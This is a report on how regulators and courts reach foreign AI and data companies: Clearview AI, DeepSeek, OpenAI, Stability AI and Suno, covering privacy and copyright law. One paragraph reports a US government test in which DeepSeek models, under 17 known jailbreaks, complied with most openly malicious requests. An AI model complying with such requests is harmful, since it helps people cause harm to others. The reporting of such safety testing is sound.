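Kastlová's report, commissioned by the EU's own data protection board, gives Clearview some support on international law. Countries usually need to show a substantial local effect to justify regulating conduct abroad. The GDPR does not require one, so it may apply to companies with little effect in Europe. Kastlová calls the lawfulness of this claim to jurisdiction "questionable at best", but accepts that it is reasonable policy because people anywhere can misuse data taken from the internet. The regulators' case against Clearview is stronger than most of this type, because its database makes people identifiable and searches of it can have serious consequences.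 If only foreign police run the searches, though, many of those consequences will occur outside Europe.

### What American law achieved

The clearest change in Clearview's behaviour came from a lawsuit in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue over the use of their face data and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in state court and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Act, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out.

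Clearview's customers originally included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. According to the Seventh Circuit, it has sold only to federal and state agencies and their contractors since at least the settlement. When other states passed biometric privacy laws, Clearview extended the opt-out to them or stopped doing business there. Illinois residents can ask to be left out of searches under a court-backed scheme, but Clearview disregards the Dutch regulator's order. The Illinois court had power over an American company that could not simply ignore it, so it did not need to prove more harm than the Dutch regulator did.

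Getting money out of Clearview has been difficult in the United States too. People from across the country brought a class action on behalf of everyone in the database. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview was short of capital and could not make a large immediate payment. The later settlement gave the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. The class would be paid if Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

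The settlement drew strong objections because it put no new limits on Clearview's business. Public Citizen, a campaign group representing two objectors, argued that the settlement effectively required class members to endorse the activity they had sued over. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of states also objected and wanted at least an opt-out for everyone in the country. The trial court approved the settlement in March 2025.

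On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit set that approval aside because of how the deal divided the money. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody had separately represented the people who got one share. The court did not reject the deal for letting Clearview carry on. It accepted that an injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have used up the company's assets before it paid anyone. The case is now back in the trial court, and any new settlement may differ from the old one.

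Clearview's shortage of money thus hindered both the European fines and the American class action. The ACLU's injunction worked better because it restricted whom Clearview could sell to, and complying did not take millions of dollars. The company could still collect photographs and sell searches to the government. American politicians may yet press it about those government sales. IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (1 December 2026) reported that House Democrats were questioning 12 contractors of the Department of Homeland Security about their contracts, personal data and surveillance safeguards.

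### Customers, directors and prosecutors in Europe

European authorities can still act against Clearview's potential customers, who, unlike Clearview, have offices and bank accounts in Europe. The Dutch regulator warned that using Clearview is illegal and that Dutch organisations doing so could expect "hefty fines". It could collect these fines at home, unlike a fine on Clearview. The warning probably helps to keep Clearview out of the European market, though it is hard to know how much, since the company says it has no customers there. But it can't remove a European's face from the database or stop a foreign police force from searching for it. Losing access to the European market would also matter less to Clearview, which can do without European customers, than to a chatbot operator such as DeepSeek, which has users there.

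In September 2024, the Dutch regulator also announced that it would investigate whether Clearview's managers could be held personally liable. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said directors are liable if they know that the company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. Clearview's public dispute with regulators would help to prove that its directors knew, though they could reply that they sincerely believed European law did not apply. A fine on a director living in the United States would meet the same obstacle in court as a fine on the company. But a director may travel to Europe or own property there, so the threat could affect them even if the company has nothing there.

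Kastlová suggests that authorities could also tell complainants that they can sue Clearview for compensation themselves. American courts can recognise a European judgment that compensates a victim, because it isn't a penalty. The claimant would still have to show that Clearview had enough contact with the European country for that country's courts to hear the case. Kastlová doubts that scraping public data and making it available would be enough without some other connection to the country.

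The privacy group noyb has filed a criminal complaint against Clearview. The complaint asks prosecutors to act but is not itself a charge. If prosecutors take it up, they have an advantage over data protection authorities, because EU countries have binding treaties with the United States on legal assistance in criminal matters. Kastlová notes that data protection authorities might also be able to use these treaties, but only where the GDPR violation is a crime. American help is far from assured, since the Seventh Circuit observed that the objectors to the settlement had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate.

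## How do regulators deal with chatbots run from abroad?

Unlike Clearview AI, a chatbot operator that serves Europeans from abroad has users in Europe, and regulators can threaten to block its access to them. Whether the threat works depends largely on how much the company wants those users.

Enforcement also depends on where the company has offices. If it has none in the EU, every national data protection authority there may investigate it and issue orders under the GDPR, but none can easily enforce them. If the company opens a main office in one EU country, the GDPR's one-stop shop puts that country's authority in charge of cross-border cases. The company then deals mostly with one regulator, which has real power to enforce its orders. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, still had no EU office in mid-2026. OpenAI opened one in Ireland while Italy was investigating it.

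### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to ask what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company said it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR.

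The Garante confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and people who had already registered could still use the service. It therefore concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and that the GDPR applied. DeepSeek's position was weak anyway, because withdrawing the app from Italian stores suggests that it had been offering the app to people in Italy.

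On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a clear legal basis for each use of data. It also objected that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the security the GDPR requires, had no authorised representative in the EU and had not properly answered its questions. Disobeying the order can lead to fines and a criminal penalty, but both companies named in the order are in China.

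The effect of the Garante's order is unclear. DeepSeek had withdrawn the app before the order, apparently in response to the regulator's questions alone. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the service as "effectively excluded" from Italy. That goes further than the order itself, since the website was open on the day of the ban. The ban was still in force in early 2026.

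Regulators in a dozen other European countries also made inquiries or opened investigations, and the EDPB widened its task force on ChatGPT to cover other AI services. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces the results. The quickest came in Greece, where the authority ordered DeepSeek on 21 May 2025 to appoint a representative in the EU. A week later the company named Prighter, a Vienna firm.

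Christakis and Raj call the duty to appoint a representative a powerful lever, and the Greek order suggests that DeepSeek will comply with specific demands that are cheap to meet. But a representative isn't an establishment, so DeepSeek still had no lead authority. The company also rewrote its privacy policy for Europeans, who can now opt out of having their data used for training. Regulators have no obvious way to check that DeepSeek honours those requests, and the company still stores the data in China.

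### App stores as a point of enforcement

DeepSeek has no office in Europe, but Apple and Google, which distribute its apps, do. In May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from their German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app as illegal content to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which run the stores in Europe (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

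The authority used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets people report illegal content to the platform that carries it. The platform has to review the report promptly but can disagree. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that Apple and Google both declined to remove the app, which was still in their German stores in January 2026.

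The legal argument in the notice was open to dispute. The Berlin authority relied on Article 46 of the GDPR, which restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU. Christakis points out that when a German types a question into DeepSeek, the text goes straight to a server in China without passing through a European company. Under the EDPB's guidelines, such direct collection is not a "transfer", although the rest of the GDPR still applies. TikTok's position was different because its Irish company was responsible for the data that staff in China could read. A company with no European office therefore avoids the GDPR's transfer rules.

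The Berlin authority's partial answer is that DeepSeek also passes the data to other companies in China, which process it on DeepSeek's behalf. That step looks more like a transfer. The Garante avoided the problem by relying on Article 32, which requires companies to keep data secure wherever they are.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects to this approach. It questions whether Apple and Google should judge complicated privacy disputes, and warns that non-binding notices could make an app "illegal" in one EU country while it remains fine in another. The objection is fair when the law is as unclear as it was here, but weaker when the law bans a type of product outright, as the EU has done with AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Apple can tell whether an app does this much more easily than it can tell whether Chinese law protects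 Germans' data. The ban took effect at the start of December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. The European Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

Even a successful removal from an app store only stops new downloads. People who already have the app can usually keep using it, and a chatbot's website doesn't depend on an app store. Christakis and Raj, citing research by Microsoft, note that some Huawei phones appear to come with DeepSeek already installed.

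### What South Korea obtained

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) got considerably more cooperation from DeepSeek, without a formal ban. DeepSeek had no local office there either, and the PIPC sent its first questions by email. On 31 January 2025 DeepSeek replied that it had failed to take Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide. In mid-February it withdrew its app from Korean stores at the PIPC's suggestion, and the regulator's vice chairperson said the app would stay off them while the authorities examined the service, as Fortune (2025) reported. Existing users kept their access.

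On 24 April, the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without informing the users or getting their consent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) puts the number of companies at four, and MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) at "four to five". One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, received details of users' devices and the full text of their prompts. DeepSeek said it used the company to improve security and the app's interface. The PIPC considered it unnecessary to send the text of the prompts, and DeepSeek had stopped doing so on 10 April.

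The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, appoint a Korean representative and improve its security. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such recommendations within ten days is treated as if it had received a binding order and must report on its progress within 60 days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek published a policy in Korean and put the app back in the stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after withdrawing it. Christakis and Raj say DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it did so only partially. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

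Korean users therefore got age checks, a policy they could read, a way to opt out of having their data used for training, and an end to one unnecessary flow of data. DeepSeek apparently did not add servers in Korea. In its current policy, it tells users worldwide that it collects, processes and stores their data in China.

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons why DeepSeek cooperated more in Korea than in Europe. The first is the PIPC's record. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the PIPC ruled a transfer of data to China illegal in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, and ordered the deletion of an AI model. The second is Korea's stricter rules on local representatives, though these took effect only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had made most of its changes. The third is that Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European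 country. That is possible, although the app was free in both places.

The number of regulators may explain as much of the difference between Korea and Europe. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 staff when it released R1. It dealt with one authority in Korea, which gave it a list of changes and a way to return to the app stores, but it faced a dozen in Europe, where one regulator's approval would not have bound the others.

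It isn't clear how much any of this reduced the use of DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft's estimates that its market share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but low in Europe and North America. They give regulators part of the credit for the low Western figures. But Europeans and Americans also had ChatGPT and its competitors, which are restricted or unavailable in several of the countries where DeepSeek did best, so DeepSeek's share might have been low in the West anyway.

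### OpenAI and the Italian fine

OpenAI had no EU establishment either when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended access in Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended its order and told the company what to change. Within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training on their data and introduced age checks.

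The Garante used much the same power against two companies without a recognised European office, but only OpenAI met its demands. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and wanted to be in Italy, whereas DeepSeek denied having entered the market. The 2023 order worked because OpenAI had something to lose by defying it, and the lack of a local office mattered little.

The Garante kept investigating the events around the launch and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not told people enough about this, had not reported the March fault to the regulator and had launched without age checks. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

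By then OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. It had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante opened formal proceedings three weeks before the recognition and adopted its decision nearly nine months afterwards. OpenAI argued that the case should have gone to Ireland in February 2024.

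On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, agreed and annulled both the fine and the campaign. The GDPR has no explicit rule for when a company acquires an EU establishment halfway through a case, so the court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which is not binding but carries weight as guidance. Under that opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already reached a final decision.

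The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing violations. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones that had ended before February 2024. The court rejected the distinction. The opinion says it deals "mainly" with continuing violations, which implies that it covers others too. The Garante's approach would also have forced courts to decide what kind of violation had occurred before deciding who could investigate it. The court added that other national authorities had handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

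The court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law, because it ruled on only the first of the company's ten grounds of appeal. It had each side bear its own costs because the questions were new. When the ruling came out, the Garante said it could not assess whether to appeal until it had the court's reasons, which were published in May. The regulator's web page for its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), now contains only a notice that the decision has been "temporarily" removed.

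### Can Ireland take over the old violations?

Sources disagree about whether the Irish authority can now take over the case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) says that the file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish authority will presumably deal with it. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique from June 2026, doubts that it can. It argues that a lead authority gets its powers from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI's launch violations happened before the company had one in Ireland. If the Italian authority has lost its power over those violations and the Irish authority never acquired any, nobody can punish them.

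The critique applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek. Suppose the company opened an office in an EU country and had it recognised a month before one of the dozen investigating authorities was due to fine it. Under the Rome ruling, all their pending cases would have to move to a new lead authority. If that authority could not punish violations that had ended before the office opened, DeepSeek would escape those penalties by setting up a subsidiary.

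The Rome court did not see this gap, and the 2019 opinion suggests there isn't one. It says that proceedings continue before the new lead authority, which makes little sense unless that authority can deal with what happened earlier. But the opinion isn't binding, and no court has tested whether Ireland could fine OpenAI for events in 2022. The critique suggests that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question. In the meantime, the ruling gives companies a reason to open an EU office while a national investigation is still open.

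The timing doesn't suggest that OpenAI did this on purpose. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary before the Garante had acted, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, notes that the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks the investigations of 2023 helped push OpenAI and other developers into opening European offices, which would make the subsidiary partly a success for regulators.

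### The one-stop shop in practice

Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission leads a large share of AI cases. Critics consider it slow and too lenient. According to PPC Land, the privacy group noyb says that only 0.6% of the Commission's fines against big companies have been collected. Much of the remainder is under appeal, so the figure reflects the length of litigation more than the Commission's enforcement power. Unlike Clearview, these companies have European subsidiaries and revenue from which a regulator could eventually collect.

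If other authorities object to the lead authority's draft decision, the EDPB can settle the dispute. In 2021 it made the Irish regulator increase a fine on WhatsApp, and the final fine was €225 million. According to the Rome court, other authorities can still act on their own when a case affects only people in their own country, when the lead authority declines to take it, or when they need urgent temporary measures. A chatbot whose provider has an Irish office could therefore still face an emergency ban in Italy like the one in 2023, if the Garante could show urgency.

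Ireland's clearest results on AI have come from negotiation. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on the public posts of adults in Europe. Before training resumed in May 2025, Meta made it easier for users to object, gave them clearer notices, and added technical measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. A single authority could get these concessions because Meta had an Irish establishment, held the posts and was building the model itself.

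### Grok and the division between X and xAI

The social network X held its users' posts, while xAI, a separate company that Elon Musk also controlled, developed the Grok chatbot. In August 2024 the Irish regulator, which is the lead authority for X, applied urgently to Ireland's High Court to stop the use of EU users' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop this permanently, and the case ended on that basis in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

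The regulator did not need to reach xAI to get this result, because it could stop X from supplying the posts. But X's undertaking covered only X's posts. If xAI also trained Grok on text copied from other websites, an agreement with X would not affect that training, and xAI would hold the training records.

To pursue xAI, the developer, an authority would first have to show that the GDPR covers it, for example because it offers Grok to people in the EU. If xAI had its own main establishment in an EU country, that country's authority would lead. Otherwise, each national authority could act against xAI separately, but would have the same trouble enforcing its orders as with DeepSeek. If Grok reached Europeans through X, the Irish regulator could still question X's Irish office about X's own handling of their data.

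When two companies split the work, a regulator may therefore be unable to reach the developer but still able to reach its supplier and distributor. DeepSeek, by contrast, collects its users' data, trains the model and runs the chatbot itself, so the app stores are the only comparable partners European regulators can approach.

### When someone else hosts the model

DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so a European hospital or software company can offer a chatbot based on one of them without sending anything to DeepSeek. The table compares the main ways of using the same model.

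| Who runs the model | Where users' prompts go | Whom the user's regulator can address |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, through its app or website | China | DeepSeek, through its representative; the app stores |
| A host in the user's country | Servers in that country, if the host keeps them there | The host, which has staff and property within reach |
| A host in a third country | The third country | The host, if it has a local office or wants to keep its local customers |
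| The user | The user's own computer | In practice, nobody |

Local hosting solves the problem that worried European authorities most. Prompts stay in the country, and Chinese authorities can't demand them from DeepSeek because DeepSeek never receives them. A regulator can inspect the host's servers, read its contracts and fine it. Ko Hak-soo, the head of the PIPC, called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged" while his agency was investigating DeepSeek's app. He also wanted agencies to watch for security problems (Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply*, whose translated headline gets his name and office wrong).

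However, the host usually can't say whose personal data went into the training or whether anyone had a right to use it. DeepSeek holds any training records. If a regulator concluded the training was unlawful, it could order local hosts to stop using the model, but only one at a time. The deletion order in the Kakao Pay case would not work here, because thousands of other people already have copies of the model.

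Some faults are also in a model's weights, so they remain wherever it is run. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on local machines. Christakis reports that it used 17 known "jailbreaks", or wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. The DeepSeek models complied with 94% to 100% of openly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. They also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. These figures are for 2025 models, but the test shows that a model moved to a trusted host still behaves much as its developer made it, unless the host adds safeguards or retrains it.

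The growth of local copies also makes it harder to tell whether regulation slowed DeepSeek's spread. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation had no discernible effect on its growth worldwide, citing a 960% rise in downloads of its models from Hugging Face in the nine months after R1 came out. But that figure counts downloads of model weights, which neither the Italian ban nor the Berlin notice restricted. Both concerned the app and the online service. Some organisations may have downloaded the models to avoid sending data to China, though the figures don't show how many.

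The United States has tried to ban DeepSeek's model as well as its service, at least within its own government. Kitson (2026), in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*, reports that on 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's tools and other companies' applications built on its technology. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that the other companies' applications are hard to track and that the order doesn't affect private computers. By early 2026, Hugging Face already listed more than a thousand models derived from DeepSeek's R1. An agency can search its machines for DeepSeek's own app, but it will often have to rely on suppliers to tell it whether their products contain a derived model.

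## Does training a model abroad put it beyond a country's law?

A company that hosts an open-weight model at home runs a model that another developer trained, often abroad. Whether that training can still break the law at home depends on the field of law. Copyright law mostly depends on where the copying happens, so a developer who copies works abroad is usually subject only to foreign copyright law. Data protection law also depends on where the company and the people whose data it uses are located, so it is harder to avoid by training abroad.

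### Getty's attempt to reach a model trained in America

Getty Images' main complaint against Stability AI was that the company had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap* explains that the British courts could not consider this complaint because the training had been done in the United States. The complaint had looked promising in Britain because the country has no explicit copyright exception for commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works.

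Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it had no evidence of training in the UK, and a linked claim about its database rights fell too, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Stability's witnesses testified that nobody had downloaded training datasets onto British computers or servers, Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI* reports. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* says the judge later had the court's order record that Getty withdrew the claim at the very end and that she had not ruled on it. The case therefore doesn't settle whether training on unlicensed pictures in Britain is lawful. Getty told Press Gazette that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single developer, which it blamed on the lack of transparency rules.

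Getty's second argument relied on a rule about imports. Under British law, a person infringes copyright by importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule clearly covers a pirated book. Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion's weights, since making them in Britain would have involved copying Getty's photographs. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) calls this a novel attempt to overcome the territorial limits of copyright, and points out that a win for Getty could have made every generative model trained on unlicensed works infringing once someone downloaded it in the UK.

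On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of the argument. She held that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded file can qualify (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she also held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and found that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (Sidley, 2025, *UK first copyright vs AI decision*). She relied on expert evidence from Professor Brox that training does not store the pictures in the model. This evidence was unchallenged (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI*).

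Stability won this point because its model did not store protected pictures, and where the model was trained made no difference. A developer could still infringe British copyright by offering a foreign-trained model that does store them, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

The ruling may be overturned. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the judge let Getty appeal on the import argument after a hearing in December 2025. Getty took that argument to the Court of Appeal in the same week that Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty wins, British copyright could apply to many models trained abroad, but the appeal would not revive the training claim that Getty abandoned.

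### Songs inside the model

A week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court found that two of OpenAI's models did contain protected works. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

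A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities for the memorised lyrics were often close to 100%. OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a dataset, but not lyrics that stay in the finished model, where they no longer serve any analysis.

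Under this reasoning, a rights holder has a claim without proving where the training took place, because a model that contains a song is a new copy on every server that stores it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could comply with that part of the order by hosting the model in another country, but it would still face a claim over the model's outputs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court also treated delivering the lyrics to a user as a reproduction. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

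Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the mining exception by penalising memorisation that was only incidental to training. The objection has some merit, because a developer can't easily predict which works a model will memorise. But a user who asks for the lyrics gets them even if OpenAI didn't intend the model to memorise them.

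The British and German rulings conflict less than they seem to. The London judge had unchallenged evidence that one image generator stored no pictures, while the Munich case concerned a language model that reproduced song lyrics. Models tend to memorise works that appear many times in their training data, such as the lyrics of a hit song. The Munich reasoning may therefore do little to help the owner of a rarely copied photograph, even in Germany.

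### A German order about copying in America

The same Munich court went much further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American maker of music-generating software. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls it the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno accepted that it had trained on them and had extracted them from YouTube by "stream-ripping", which saves a stream as a permanent file and bypasses YouTube's technical protection.

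A court can hear a case and decide it under another country's law. The Munich court relied on section 131 of Germany's law on collecting societies to hear the claim about training in the United States. That section, reproduced in Conflict of Laws' *Muscles from Munich* (2026), assigns collecting societies' claims to courts by district, and the judges read it as also letting them decide related infringements abroad. Pinsent Masons explains that they applied German law to the service and American law to the training.

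That meant deciding whether the training was "fair use", an American defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Suno argued that the court had no power to decide this. The judges did their own analysis and rejected the defence, because Suno's output was substantially similar to the songs even with simple prompts, and its service competed with the originals. They considered two American cases that developers had largely won, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, to be different because nobody in those cases had shown that the output closely reproduced the training works.

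*German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published in a journalists' union's The Freelance, reports that the judges compared Suno's model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also stores an imperfect version of the original. They found that the songs were memorised in versions of the model on German servers.

The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in its models, stop offering the model in Germany and stop copying the songs for training in the United States. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* (2026) reports a penalty of €250,000 per breach.

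The judgment may still be overturned on appeal, and few claimants could copy GEMA's approach. On the court's reading, only collecting societies can use section 131 this way, so a record label or publisher suing alone would need another basis for jurisdiction. GEMA may also struggle to enforce the American part of the order, because a penalty owed to a German court would probably meet the same obstacle in the United States as the European fines on Clearview AI. But Suno has German customers and has kept models on German servers, so the parts of the order about Germany are easier to enforce.

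### What the EU's highest court has been asked

The Hungarian publisher Like Company has sued Google over the Gemini chatbot, in the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, and they have not yet ruled.

Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions about training. The court's press summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only use the press publishers' right covers. He still took the view that the mining exception generally allows training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the developer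 must have lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Stream-ripping might well fail that condition too.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) also considers whether EU copyright can protect against training outside the EU. But he treats this as one of the hypothetical questions, and he warns that some of his views on those are provisional. If the judges follow his advice on which questions to answer, they will not rule on foreign training in this case.

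They would still rule on the chatbot's answers, and liability for those answers does not depend on where Google trained Gemini. Gemini can fetch a news article while a user waits and base its reply on it. In Szpunar's view, this may infringe the publisher's right if Gemini got round a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, but reporting the bare facts would not infringe. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken effective measures against it.

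### Why some countries attract training

Several countries let developers copy works for training without a licence, on different conditions.

| Where the copying happens | May a company copy works to train a commercial model? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | No purpose of enjoying the works' expression; no unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore | Yes | Lawful access; copies only for analysis; little sharing |
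| EU | Generally yes, in the Advocate General's view | Lawful access; owners can opt out |
| United States | Sometimes, as fair use | Courts decide case by case |
| United Kingdom | Not without a licence, in general | The mining exception covers only non-commercial research |

Japan's exception, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, has been in force since 2019. It allows any necessary use of a work if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, and it names data analysis as an example. The idea is that authors should be paid when people get pleasure or instruction from their work, which does not happen when software computes statistics from it. The exception covers commercial use, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. But it does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In its 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural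 Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. The agency also thinks the exception does not cover training a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, because the developer wants people to enjoy that expression.

Singapore's exception, section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, covers "computational data analysis". It is also open to businesses, and contracts can't exclude it, so a website's terms of use can't take away the right to copy for analysis. The developer must have lawful access and may not bypass a paywall. It generally can't rely on the exception for copies it knows are pirated, and it can share its copies only for narrow purposes such as checking results. A developer that collects a dataset in Singapore and passes it to a separate company for training could therefore lose the protection, leaving it worse off than if it had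 done both steps itself.

American law protects AI developers less than they had hoped. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material owned by Thomson Reuters. Getty is suing Stability in the United States as well, and Suno faces claims there from Universal and Sony. An American developer that trains its models at home may therefore face an uncertain and expensive American rule instead of a clear British one.

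In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception for commercial training that copyright owners could opt out of, but it dropped this as its preferred option in March 2026. Commercial developers who don't want to buy licences therefore still have a reason to copy works in other countries.

Each of these exceptions protects only copying in its own country. Article 30-4 is a defence to a Japanese claim about copying in Japan, and cannot excuse a reproduction in Munich. If a model trained lawfully in Tokyo reproduces German song lyrics for German users, GEMA could sue on the same grounds it used against OpenAI.

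### The AI Act's copyright duty

The EU has tried to remove the advantage of training under looser rules. Article 53 of its AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy has to identify and respect opt-outs from the mining exception. They also have to publish a summary of the model's training content.

The Act's claim to cover foreign training appears in recital 106, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles. Under the recital, the duty applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the purpose as preventing regulatory arbitrage, but it also reports that the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks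 the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, identifies a conflict between copyright, which regulates training under the law of the place where it occurs, and the AI Act, which regulates any model made available in the EU. If a developer trains in Virginia on photographs whose owners have opted out under EU law, EU copyright law does not cover the copying, so a policy of complying with that law might require nothing of the developer.

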